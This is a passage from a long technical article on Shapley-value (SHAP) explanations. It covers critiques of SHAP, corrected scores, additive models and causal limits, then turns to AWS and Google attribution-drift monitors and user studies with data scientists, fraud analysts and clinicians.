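The +0.125 is correct as a statement about averages, because a clean report raises the chance of approval across all applicants. But a customer service agent who told this customer that the report had counted in their favour would be wrong. Calling the report irrelevant would also leave something out. If the model treated this person as a new customer, it would approve them because of the clean report.

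The published debate has been less informative than the examples. NeurIPS, the conference that published Lundberg and Lee's paper, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and *Communications of the ACM* printed the critique the following year. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend its use by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the discoveries it has contributed to, and they reply that a method's popularity does not show that it is rigorous. They also reject the suggestion that domain experts should check SHAP's results, arguing that experts are likely to make mistakes when the model is complex.

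The critics are right to object to the word "importance" and to how people read a score of 0. They quote an early claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That is true if "no influence" means that the feature changes nothing in any coalition, but the converse is false, because A has a score of 0 and still influences the prediction. The critics go too far, though, when they treat every departure from relevance as an error. Létoffé and colleagues define a "misleading" score as one that fails to match relevance, so their theorems show that two definitions differ. Whether the difference misleads someone depends on what that person wanted to know.

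Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had reached a similar conclusion by another route. They argued that both ways of filling in absent features cause mathematical problems, and that the remedies introduce new complications, such as a need for causal reasoning. They also questioned additivity, which helps single out one formula but gives no reason to think that separate numbers describe a model whose features act jointly. Finally, they objected that users have no standard way to turn a Shapley value into a statement about what the model does. In the bureau example, it takes several sentences to explain what the exact score of +0.125 means.

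### The critics' corrected scores

Marques-Silva does not think Shapley's theory is wrong. He blames the choice of v, and Marques-Silva and colleagues propose replacing the average prediction with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't

A feature now gets credit only in orders where adding it completes a sufficient set. The idea comes from voting theory. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the A and B example, A gets 1 and B gets 0. For the refused loan applicant, income and debt get 0.5 each and history gets 0. In the bureau example, customer status and the internal record get 0.5 each, and the report gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues report that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.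 The scores also work for categories with no numerical order, where an average prediction would be meaningless.

In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva also described a milder change, which keeps the averaging but applies it to a different quantity, the chance that the prediction stays the same. In the A and B example, that chance is 0.5 when nothing is known, 1 when A is known and 0.5 when B is known, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. This supports the view that the ordinary score went wrong there because it measured the size of the output, while the critics cared only about whether the output changed. The milder change doesn't help with yes-or-no models such as the bureau example, where the two quantities are essentially the same.

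The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so a loan officer couldn't tell whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant, or by how many points. They can also change a lot when the model changes slightly. Suppose the output for (1, 0) were 1.01 instead of 1. With no tolerance, A would no longer guarantee the output, and the corrected scores would jump from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each. The ordinary scores would move by less than 0.005. A tolerance prevents this jump, but someone has to choose it, and outputs just inside the limit will still count differently from those just outside it.

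Computing the corrected scores is also difficult. Proving that a set of features guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception, and Marques-Silva lists neural networks among the models for which such proofs remain hard in practice. The critics' software, nuSHAP, therefore looks for exceptions only in a sample of rows. A set passes if no row in the sample combines the applicant's values for those features with a different prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result is accurate for the sample but may not be for the model. If the sample contains exact incomes and nobody else in it has the applicant's income, income alone passes the test, even if the model ignores income. Users can avoid this by telling nuSHAP to treat similar incomes as equal, but this is another choice that affects the scores.

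Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP library on 11 datasets, using the same sampled rows for both. They measured agreement among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to first place. When they ranked SHAP scores by absolute value, the average agreement was 0.84 on a four-feature dataset of iris flowers, and 0.50 and 0.69 on two datasets with six features. It was 0.31 on a census income dataset with 14 features. On the datasets with more than 40 features, it ranged from 0.43 to 0, with the lowest value on images of handwritten digits.

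They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong for the three smallest datasets, although short lists also overlap more by chance. For the larger datasets, the choice of definition clearly changes which features rank highest. They treat nuSHAP's ranking as correct, so the experiment cannot show which ranking is better. They also did not test whether people understand a model better with the corrected scores. The approach is promising for someone who needs to know which facts were enough for a particular decision, but it does not replace a score in points.

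### Models that the scores describe faithfully

For one class of models, most of this dispute disappears. A generalised additive model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curves can have any shape, but no feature affects what another one does. When a feature joins a coalition and its reference values give way to the applicant's, the output changes by the same amount whichever features are already present. With interventional filling, each Shapley value is therefore

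φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − the average of fᵢ over the reference rows

In a model without joint effects, a feature makes the same contribution in every order, so nothing cancels between orders. Plotting the feature's scores against its values gives the model's curve for that feature, shifted by a constant. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values recover such models. They also extend the method to models with joint effects by adding terms for pairs of features, then groups of three, and so on. The extended explanation recovers any model whose joint effects involve no more features than the explanation's largest terms.

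The A and B example needs only one extra term, for the joint effect. Knowing only A moves the average from 0.5 to 1, an effect of +0.5. Knowing only B moves it from 0.5 to 1.5, an effect of +1. If the two effects simply added, knowing both would bring the output to 2, but it is only 1, so the joint effect is −1. A reader who saw these three numbers would know that A matters and that the two features work against each other. The Shapley values split the −1 equally between the features, which leaves 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the reader can't recover the three numbers from these two.

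Including pair terms makes the explanation much longer. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, and an applicant is unlikely to read a list of 210 numbers. The SHAP library can calculate pair terms for tree models, so an analyst can at least look for large ones before relying on the shorter list.

Customers can also check for joint effects using only the scores they already have. In an additive model, two applicants with the same income always get the same income score if the reference rows stay the same. In the toy loan model, income's score against the high earner is −35 for the applicant with heavy debts but would be −20 for someone with the same low income and no heavy debts. A wide spread of exact scores at one feature value is a sign that the feature's effect depends on other features. If there is almost no spread for any feature, the single numbers probably describe the model well,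 at least for applicants like those in the data. With estimated scores, some of the spread will be sampling error.

Given this result, a lender can also avoid the argument over what the scores mean by deploying an additive model and publishing the model's curves. The Shapley values then add little beyond a convenient comparison with the average applicant. The lender may lose some accuracy if joint effects matter in its data, as they do in the toy model.

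### What the scores cannot reveal about the model

Many users want to know how the model would respond if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that for this purpose, conclusions drawn from the scores can be no better than random guesses. Their theorem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that meets two conditions:

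- Completeness, which is efficiency with the average prediction as the reference.
- Linearity, which extends additivity to weighted sums of models.

The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, one whose models can behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Finally, it assumes that the user draws the conclusion from the scores, without testing the model directly.

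A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the average score is 60 and an applicant scores 70. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, +10. The score might rise steadily with income in one model, but peak just below the applicant's income and then fall in another. Both models can have an average of 60 and give the applicant 70, so both produce the same +10, even though a small pay rise would increase the applicant's score in the first and reduce it in the second. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because adding curves for other features doesn't change the attribution income gets from its own curve.

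If the model were known to be linear, the problem would disappear, because a user could calculate the slope from the applicant's income, the average income and the +10. The theorem therefore depends on the assumed class of models. It also describes the worst case, and doesn't show that the scores are useless for a typical credit model. A user who knows that the model's output can only rise with income already knows which way a pay rise would move it.

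Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several tasks, including finding out whether a model depends on a spurious feature and advising people how to get a different outcome. They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly to answer it. In the income example, a single prediction at a slightly higher income is enough, whereas a Kernel SHAP estimate takes thousands of predictions. Anyone who can run Kernel SHAP on a model already has the access needed to query it directly.

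The same approach would help in the critics' examples. Someone who wants to know whether the bureau report affected the decision on the existing customer can change it from clean to bad and see that the refusal stands. But every question needs its own test, and a user who doesn't yet know what to ask may still find a list of Shapley values a useful starting point.

### Causes in the world

Even direct tests of the model show only what the software does. Janzing and colleagues pointed out that a program's inputs are not the person's real characteristics. An exact Shapley value can therefore describe what causes the model's prediction, but it cannot show that a feature causes the outcome the model predicts.

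To see why, imagine two towns. In the first, heavy debts cause people to miss payments because existing repayments use up their income. In the second, unstable work causes both the debts and the missed payments. The two towns could produce identical tables of past applicants. A lender would then train the same model in each, choose the same reference rows and get the same Shapley values. Yet helping people clear their debts would reduce defaults only in the first town. Because the model and the table are the same in both towns, no calculation that uses only these can distinguish them. More samples, a better baseline or the critics' corrected scores would not change this.

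Lundberg himself has warned SHAP's users about this. *Be Careful When Interpreting Predictive Models in Search of Causal Insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021), an article in the SHAP library's documentation, uses simulated data about customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, so the real causes of renewal are known. Lundberg and his coauthors trained an XGBoost model on the data and explained it with SHAP. According to the scores, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew.

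Bug reports were a valid predictor of renewal. Customers who needed the product most used it more, so they found and reported more bugs, and they also renewed more often. The data did not record how much each customer needed the product, so bug reports served as a proxy for that need. A manager who interpreted the Shapley score as a causal effect might conclude that bugs make customers more likely to renew.

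Dillon and colleagues advise analysts to answer causal questions with methods designed for that purpose. If the data include the common causes of a feature and the outcome, an analyst can estimate the feature's effect by adjusting for those causes. If an important one is missing, as it was for bug reports, the analyst needs an experiment or some other source of variation in the feature that the missing cause doesn't influence. For the lender, that could mean offering debt relief to randomly selected borrowers and comparing their default rate with everyone else's.

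## Alerts built on changes in feature rankings

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay, so it cannot quickly check whether a deployed model is still accurate. Amazon and Google offer monitors that track the model's explanations in the meantime. A sudden change in Shapley scores can be a sign that the data has changed, even though the scores may not reveal causes. The monitors combine the scores for individual predictions into one number per feature, and raise an alert when those numbers or their order change too much.

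### From local scores to a ranking

The usual global score of a feature is its mean absolute attribution:

I(j) = ( |φⱼ(1)| + |φⱼ(2)| + … + |φⱼ(N)| ) / N

Here φⱼ(1) is feature j's attribution for the first applicant, and N is the number of applicants. Google Cloud uses this average in BigQuery. For Clarify, AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* also lists two alternatives, the median attribution and the mean of the squared attributions.

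The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants against a baseline with no bankruptcy. Every applicant gets 2 points for account age. A recent bankruptcy subtracts 40 points, but only 20 applicants have had one, and the other 980 get 0 for it.

| Way of combining the local scores | Account age | Recent bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 |
| Median | 2 | 0 |
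| Mean of squares | 4 | 32 |

By the usual measure, bankruptcy matters less than half as much as account age, although it probably decides the outcome for those 20 people. A small effect on everyone and a large effect on a few people can produce the same average. In a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019, *Explainable AI for Trees*) found that some medical measurements had low global importance but were extremely important for particular individuals. They recommend plotting one dot per person for each feature, which shows the rare large effects that a bar chart of averages hides.

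### How Clarify's alert works

Clarify's drift alert runs inside SageMaker Model Monitor, a service that checks deployed models on a schedule. It takes four steps:

1. The customer runs Clarify on reference data, such as the test set, and stores the global scores.
2. Model Monitor records the live model's inputs and predictions.
3. At set intervals, such as every hour, Clarify calculates global scores for the newly recorded data.
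4. Model Monitor compares the new ranking with the stored one and logs a violation if they differ too much.

The comparison uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure best known for judging the order of search results:

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / iDCG

f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a(f′ᵢ) is that feature's importance in the reference data. The sum runs over all places. Dividing by the logarithm gives first place full weight, second place 63%, third place 50% and fourth place 43%. iDCG is the same sum with the features in their reference order, so an unchanged ranking has an nDCG of 1.

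For four features with reference importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum in the reference order is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.43, or about 0.732. If the top two features swap places, the sum falls to about 0.695, and the ratio 0.695 / 0.732 is about 0.95.

| Change in the live ranking | Reference importances in live order | nDCG | Alert below 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 | No |
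| The top two swap | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.95 | No |
| The top feature stays and the rest reverse | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.95 | No |
| The top feature falls to third | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.91 | No |
| The top feature falls to last | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Complete reversal | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.75 | Yes |

The model's most important feature can therefore drop to third place without triggering an alert. With these importances, no alert can occur while the top feature stays first.

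AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* still gives 0.90 as the alert threshold. The same page carries a notice that Model Monitor closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, so only existing customers can use the alert. The page's example is a college admissions model in which SAT scores, grades and class rank have importances of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05. Their order reverses completely in the live data, giving an nDCG of 0.69. AWS describes nDCG as ranging from 0 to 1, but 0.69 is the lowest value these three features can produce.

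How strict the threshold is depends on the model. If one feature has an importance of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, nDCG drops to 0.74 when the top feature falls to second place. If the importances are 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, even a complete reversal gives an nDCG of 0.98, so the alert can never go off. This is partly sensible, because features with nearly equal scores can swap places through sampling error alone. But a customer who leaves the threshold at 0.90 may get alerts for small ranking changes on one model and no alerts at all on another.

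The formula also uses the live scores only to rank the features, so it ignores their size. Suppose the lender's bankruptcy data stop arriving and the field reads "none" for everyone. Bankruptcy's average falls from 0.8 to 0, but if it was already the lowest-ranked feature, the ranking doesn't change and nDCG stays at 1. The model now scores bankrupt applicants 40 points too high without triggering an alert.

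Alerts don't identify which feature moved. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the violation has no feature field because the check covers the combined scores. In a sample message, drift of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9", which is confusing because 0.76 is below 0.9 and a lower nDCG means more drift. Customers can find the feature in CloudWatch, AWS's general monitoring service, where each monitoring job publishes every feature's global score, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. A lender could set its own alarm on the bankruptcy score and catch the fault that nDCG misses.

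Small batches are another weakness of the ranking alert. Hardt and colleagues explain that Clarify's bias monitor, which compares outcomes between groups, calculates a 95% confidence interval because results from little data can be noisy. They describe no such check for the ranking alert, which depends only on whether nDCG is below 0.90. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, tested the bias alarm 100 times at each setting. It was almost always right with about 2,000 rows, and right more than 80% of the time in most cases with about 200. They report no equivalent test of the ranking alert and don't explain the choice of 0.90.

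Customers can roughly check for false alarms themselves by splitting the reference data into random batches the size of a typical hour's traffic and calculating nDCG for each batch against the stored ranking. Nothing has drifted in these batches, so any value below 0.90 is a false alarm.

### Google's monitor

Google compares the size of each feature's attribution rather than the order of the features. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) explains that Vertex AI calculates each feature's average absolute attribution in live data and compares it with a reference value. Customers can set a separate threshold for each feature, and the alert identifies the feature that crossed it. If one feature's attribution falls from 0.4 to 0.31 while the next feature's stays at 0.3, Clarify's nDCG is still 1, but Google's monitor would raise an alert at any threshold below 0.09.

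According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, a monitoring job can compare current attributions with those from the training data or from earlier live data, and it runs every 24 hours by default. The same job monitors the distributions of the input features. Attribution monitoring requires Vertex Explainable AI, so it will presumably end when Google shuts that service down in March 2027.

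Both providers' monitors use absolute values, so they can miss a change of sign. Suppose a linear model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, and the baseline earns $50,000. If all applicants used to earn $60,000 and now earn $40,000, income's attribution goes from +10 to −10, but its average absolute value is still 10. Every applicant's score has fallen by 20 points, but neither provider issues an attribution alert. A check on average income would detect the drop.

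### Faults that leave the attributions unchanged

Taly and Sato give an example in which a model goes from always right to always wrong, but the attribution of the feature that caused the failure doesn't change. The correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the model copies the first feature. This is always right in the training data, where the second feature is always 0, and always wrong in live data, where the second feature is always 1. The second feature's attribution is 0 throughout because the model doesn't use it.

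These alerts can also be false alarms. If every live case has a 1 for the first feature and a 0 for the second, the first feature's average attribution against a baseline of 0 rises from 0.5 to 1, but the model's predictions are all still correct. Taly and Sato advise customers to monitor the inputs as well.

Monitoring the inputs doesn't help if only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, a change researchers call concept shift. In a recession, for example, heavily indebted borrowers may default more often, but if the same kinds of people apply, the model still gives them the same scores for the same reasons. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that a pure concept shift does not affect the model. The model's attributions therefore cannot reveal the problem, and the lender has to wait for repayment data.

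### Evidence that the alerts give early warning

Amazon and Google both present attribution drift as a sign that accuracy may be falling. Google's evidence is an incident from October 2019. One of its engineers received an alert that a feature had lost importance in a model that recommends content to billions of users. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. The cause was an infrastructure migration that left the feature missing from many cases. The engineer retrained the model, and two other features made up for the loss.

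This shows that an attribution alert can find a serious fault in a real system. It doesn't show that the alert came earlier than others would have, since a count of missing values should also have caught this fault. Nigenda and colleagues write that attribution drift can be an early signal of falling accuracy, but they cite only Taly and Sato's account for this.

Controlled tests have mostly measured whether attributions reveal a change in the data, which is easier than predicting a loss of accuracy. *Explanation Shift* (2023) used a synthetic outcome that depended on the product of two features, and changed how the features varied together. Tests on each input separately found nothing, while the same tests on the SHAP values detected the change. The 2025 study of attribution distributions had similar results in one experiment, where the best input test failed completely, but in another the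 two approaches performed about equally well. These methods compare the full distribution of SHAP values, so their success is little evidence that an alert using only the order of the averages would work.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested rankings of features by mean absolute SHAP value. They added noise to five datasets and measured model performance by ROC AUC, on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With Gaussian noise, the order of the top five features stayed the same in seven of ten tests. Zafar and colleagues consider this stability misleading, but in six of the seven, performance fell by less than 1.5 points, so an alert arguably should not have fired. The seventh is more worrying, because performance fell from 94.7 to 84.6. With a stronger kind of noise, the order changed in nine of ten tests.

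Zafar and colleagues also found harm to particular groups that the ranking did not reveal. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, noise in age and race raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the noise was added. They recommend combining SHAP with other monitors, including one that covers all the inputs together. Their combined system raised an alert in all 22 tests, but every test involved drift, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

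Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, tested whether changes in attributions show which inputs are causing a loss of performance. They simulated camera faults in four image datasets and compared the attributions before and after. In 24 of 32 tests, the correlation between the change in attributions and the actual effect on performance was below 0.1. Their own method, which estimates the performance loss and divides it among the inputs, had correlations of 0.25 to 0.82. These image results may not carry over to loan data, but they are a reason not to assume that the feature whose attribution changed most is the one to fix.

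Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) provide the most direct evidence on timing in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* They note that earlier work on tabular data had not examined whether the alarm comes before the model fails. They tested models that classify networks, using an explanation method that scores the links in a network without Shapley values. When they introduced gradual faults into networks of Bitcoin transactions, the attribution alarm went off in all 15 runs, typically 27 steps before accuracy fell. It raised no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. A monitor of the networks' structure gave slightly more warning, 32 steps, but raised false alarms in two of the 15 runs without drift.

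Szandala and Raczkowski attribute the early warning to a fallback that a model may have. If the model can classify a network from either of two patterns and one fades, it relies more on the other, so the explanation changes while the predictions are still right. In simulations, models without a good fallback typically gave no early warning. The alarm also missed some failures entirely. It did not go off in any of 15 runs on real data from the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, or in any of 30 simulated runs where extra background links made the model unreliable.

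The alternatives have weaknesses too. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Input monitors gave only sporadic alerts, caused by sampling noise. A monitor that used the true outcomes worked when those outcomes arrived a week late, but when they arrived a month late, it never raised an alert during the roughly 33-day simulation.

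Shapley values seem more useful for monitoring when they explain the model's error instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts the length of hospital procedures, using records of 147,000 of them. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly when the swap began. The method also uncovered a previously unnoticed temporary fault in the hospital's records. Lundberg and colleagues do not report detection or false-alarm rates. The method also needs the true outcomes, which a hospital has as soon as a procedure ends, but a lender would have to wait for its borrowers to repay or default.

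## How analysts, clinicians and data scientists use the scores

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about thirty people from some twenty organisations about who uses explanations. Most deployed explanations went to engineers debugging the model, not to the people affected by its predictions. Fraud analysts and doctors are between these two groups, because they see the attribution scores next to a prediction and must then make a decision about someone else.

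User studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation, whether it increases their trust in the model or their confidence in themselves, and whether it improves their decisions. Few studies measure the third, although only better decisions would make the scores trustworthy in the practical sense.

### Data scientists looking for faults

Debugging is a promising use of SHAP because users can check any problem they suspect from the scores. If the scores for age jump at exactly 38, a data scientist can count the rows with that age and may discover that someone filled in missing ages with the average. Following a false lead wastes only a few minutes. The scores don't have to be exact, or even have a clear meaning, to be useful in this way. Google's missing feature and the hospital's swapped operating rooms were both faults of this kind that people could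 confirm from other records.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), most of them at Microsoft, planted common problems in a census dataset to test whether data scientists would find them. The dataset was used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a tenth of the high earners, for example, the researchers replaced the person's age with 38, the average. In the study, published as *Interpreting Interpretability*, eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model, five with plots from the SHAP library and six with plots of a generalised additive model.

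Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd about age 38. Three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, three noticed that two columns held the same information about education, and one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, each participant found one of these four data faults, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a find. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7. Nobody worked without a tool, so the study cannot show how many faults the plots helped to uncover.

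Some participants used the plots to explain away a fault in the data. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, got the same pattern as SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" The test and the SHAP scores agreed because both came from the same faulty data. To find the error, the user would have had to check something outside the dataset, such as how the ages were collected.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists online. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready to deploy. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

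Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score axis of a local explanation represented, and 55% did not understand it at all. SHAP users answered fewer questions about their plots correctly than users of the additive model, and found the task more demanding. This is another argument for deploying an additive model, although the two groups saw different charts as well as different models. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

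These results support giving SHAP to experienced people who use it to form hypotheses. They also suggest that many data scientists treat a plausible plot as evidence that the model is sound.

### Fraud analysts' decisions

Fraud analysts have less opportunity to test what an explanation suggests, because each case takes about a minute. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three professional analysts who review payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts decide the cases in between. In the experiment, they first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk score and green if they lowered it. It came from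 Tree SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic design. Jesus and colleagues had used a sample that was half fraud. The new experiment used the real rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. It also added two placebo explanations, one listing features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

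| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Possible revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
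| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, the risk score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to chance level. Adding SHAP raised accuracy by nearly nine points, but this gain was not statistically significant. A company that compared only those two conditions might still credit SHAP with an improvement, without realising that its analysts had been at least as accurate before they saw any model output.

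In the 2022 experiment, the score improved speed and accuracy, but none of the explanations measurably improved either further. Decisions took 16 seconds longer on average with SHAP, counting a ten-minute penalty for each escalated case. Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes, weighting each mistake by the payment's value and counting a missed fraud as worse than a blocked sale. The explanations did not significantly change this figure either.

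The placebos make the result more convincing. Analysts noticed that the random and irrelevant features were poor explanations, and rated their confidence and the quality of the information lower. Yet their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations. The speed comparison is weaker evidence, because the analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

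The same experiment shows why questionnaires can mislead. Analysts rated the information as high quality in 64% of cases with SHAP, compared with 54% when they saw only the data and score. They were also sure of their decisions more often with each of the three real explanations, though the increase was significant only for LIME and TreeInterpreter. Analysts are supposed to escalate a case when they are unsure, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they escalated.

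Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and with 500 payments per condition, the study could have missed a real improvement of a few percentage points. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, larger experiment with the same basic result. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, which used identical charts but differed in how they filled in absent features.

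None of the eight versions of Shapley explanation reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Conditional filling had the largest effect on confidence, multiplying the odds of reporting higher confidence by 1.58. That would raise a 50% chance of reporting high confidence without an explanation to about 61%. The accuracy estimates are imprecise. The most accurate version multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, but the plausible range is about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful benefit is still possible.

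The choice of baseline, the data used for comparison, also affected how people felt about explanations. Using an average row, one of the options AWS suggests to Clarify customers, raised the odds of higher confidence by about half. With a baseline of zeros, participants were much less likely to call the explanation clear. Filling gaps with values from real background rows, the usual practice with the SHAP library, had no significant effect on clarity, confidence or accuracy. A company could therefore change a baseline its staff never see and make them more confident but no more accurate.

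Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Their results are consistent with automation bias but don't establish it, because they don't show whether explanations made people follow the model's wrong scores more often. The reported averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

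They also checked whether automatic quality measures, which researchers often use instead of user studies, could predict people's reactions. The measures were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on a few features, which is supposed to make them easier to read. Such measures can help engineers check an algorithm, but a vendor's benchmark is weak evidence of whether staff will find its explanations useful.

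### Clinicians' trust and acceptance

In medical studies, what clinicians say about explanations similarly differs from how the explanations affect their decisions. Most of these studies are small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of clinical decision support, which typically had fewer than 25 clinicians each.

Clinicians often like SHAP. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart-care professionals praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience. One participant said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation. Agreement with experience is reassuring, but a model that repeats what a doctor already believes may add little, and a wrong prediction can come with a familiar list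 of features.

Whether researchers find that SHAP increases trust depends partly on how they test it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report "increases trust" in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. All 12 saw the explanations, so the study had no comparison with the prediction alone. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's output with and without an explanation and found no significant change in healthcare professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

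A more informative experiment measured how far clinicians changed their minds. For *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians saw a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with both a SHAP plot and a clinical interpretation. The researchers calculated a "weight of advice", which is 0 if a clinician ignores the model and 1 if the clinician fully adopts its recommendation:

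Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's advice − first estimate)

Among residents, the average was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation added. Across all participants, usability ratings rose from 60 to 69 to 73 on a 0 to 100 scale. The SHAP plot had some effect, but clinicians responded more when it came with an explanation in medical terms.

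This is a positive result for acceptance, which matters if doctors are ignoring good advice. But a higher weight of advice is an improvement only when the advice is better than the doctor's first estimate. If the model is wrong, a more persuasive explanation can make the final decision worse. The same caution applies to *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (2026), in which clinicians rated plain-language explanations clearer than raw SHAP data (8.1 versus 6.4). A language model wrote those explanations, and a high clarity rating does not show that they described the prediction correctly.

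Some evidence suggests that SHAP explanations improve clinical decisions. In an earlier study by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists reviewed records of past operations and judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with a model's risk score and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody tested the score without the explanations, so the score could account for the whole improvement.

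SHAP explanations may be more useful for settling disputes than for improving predictions. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a hospital used a scheduling system with SHAP explanations and gave nurses an hour of training. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly looked at the explanations, and those who looked more often were more satisfied. In comments, nurses suggested that the explanations reduced conflict over schedules. This is one of the few studies of real use, but nurses who were already satisfied may have been more willing to look at the explanations. The researchers also didn't test whether nurses understood them.

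### When explanation methods disagree

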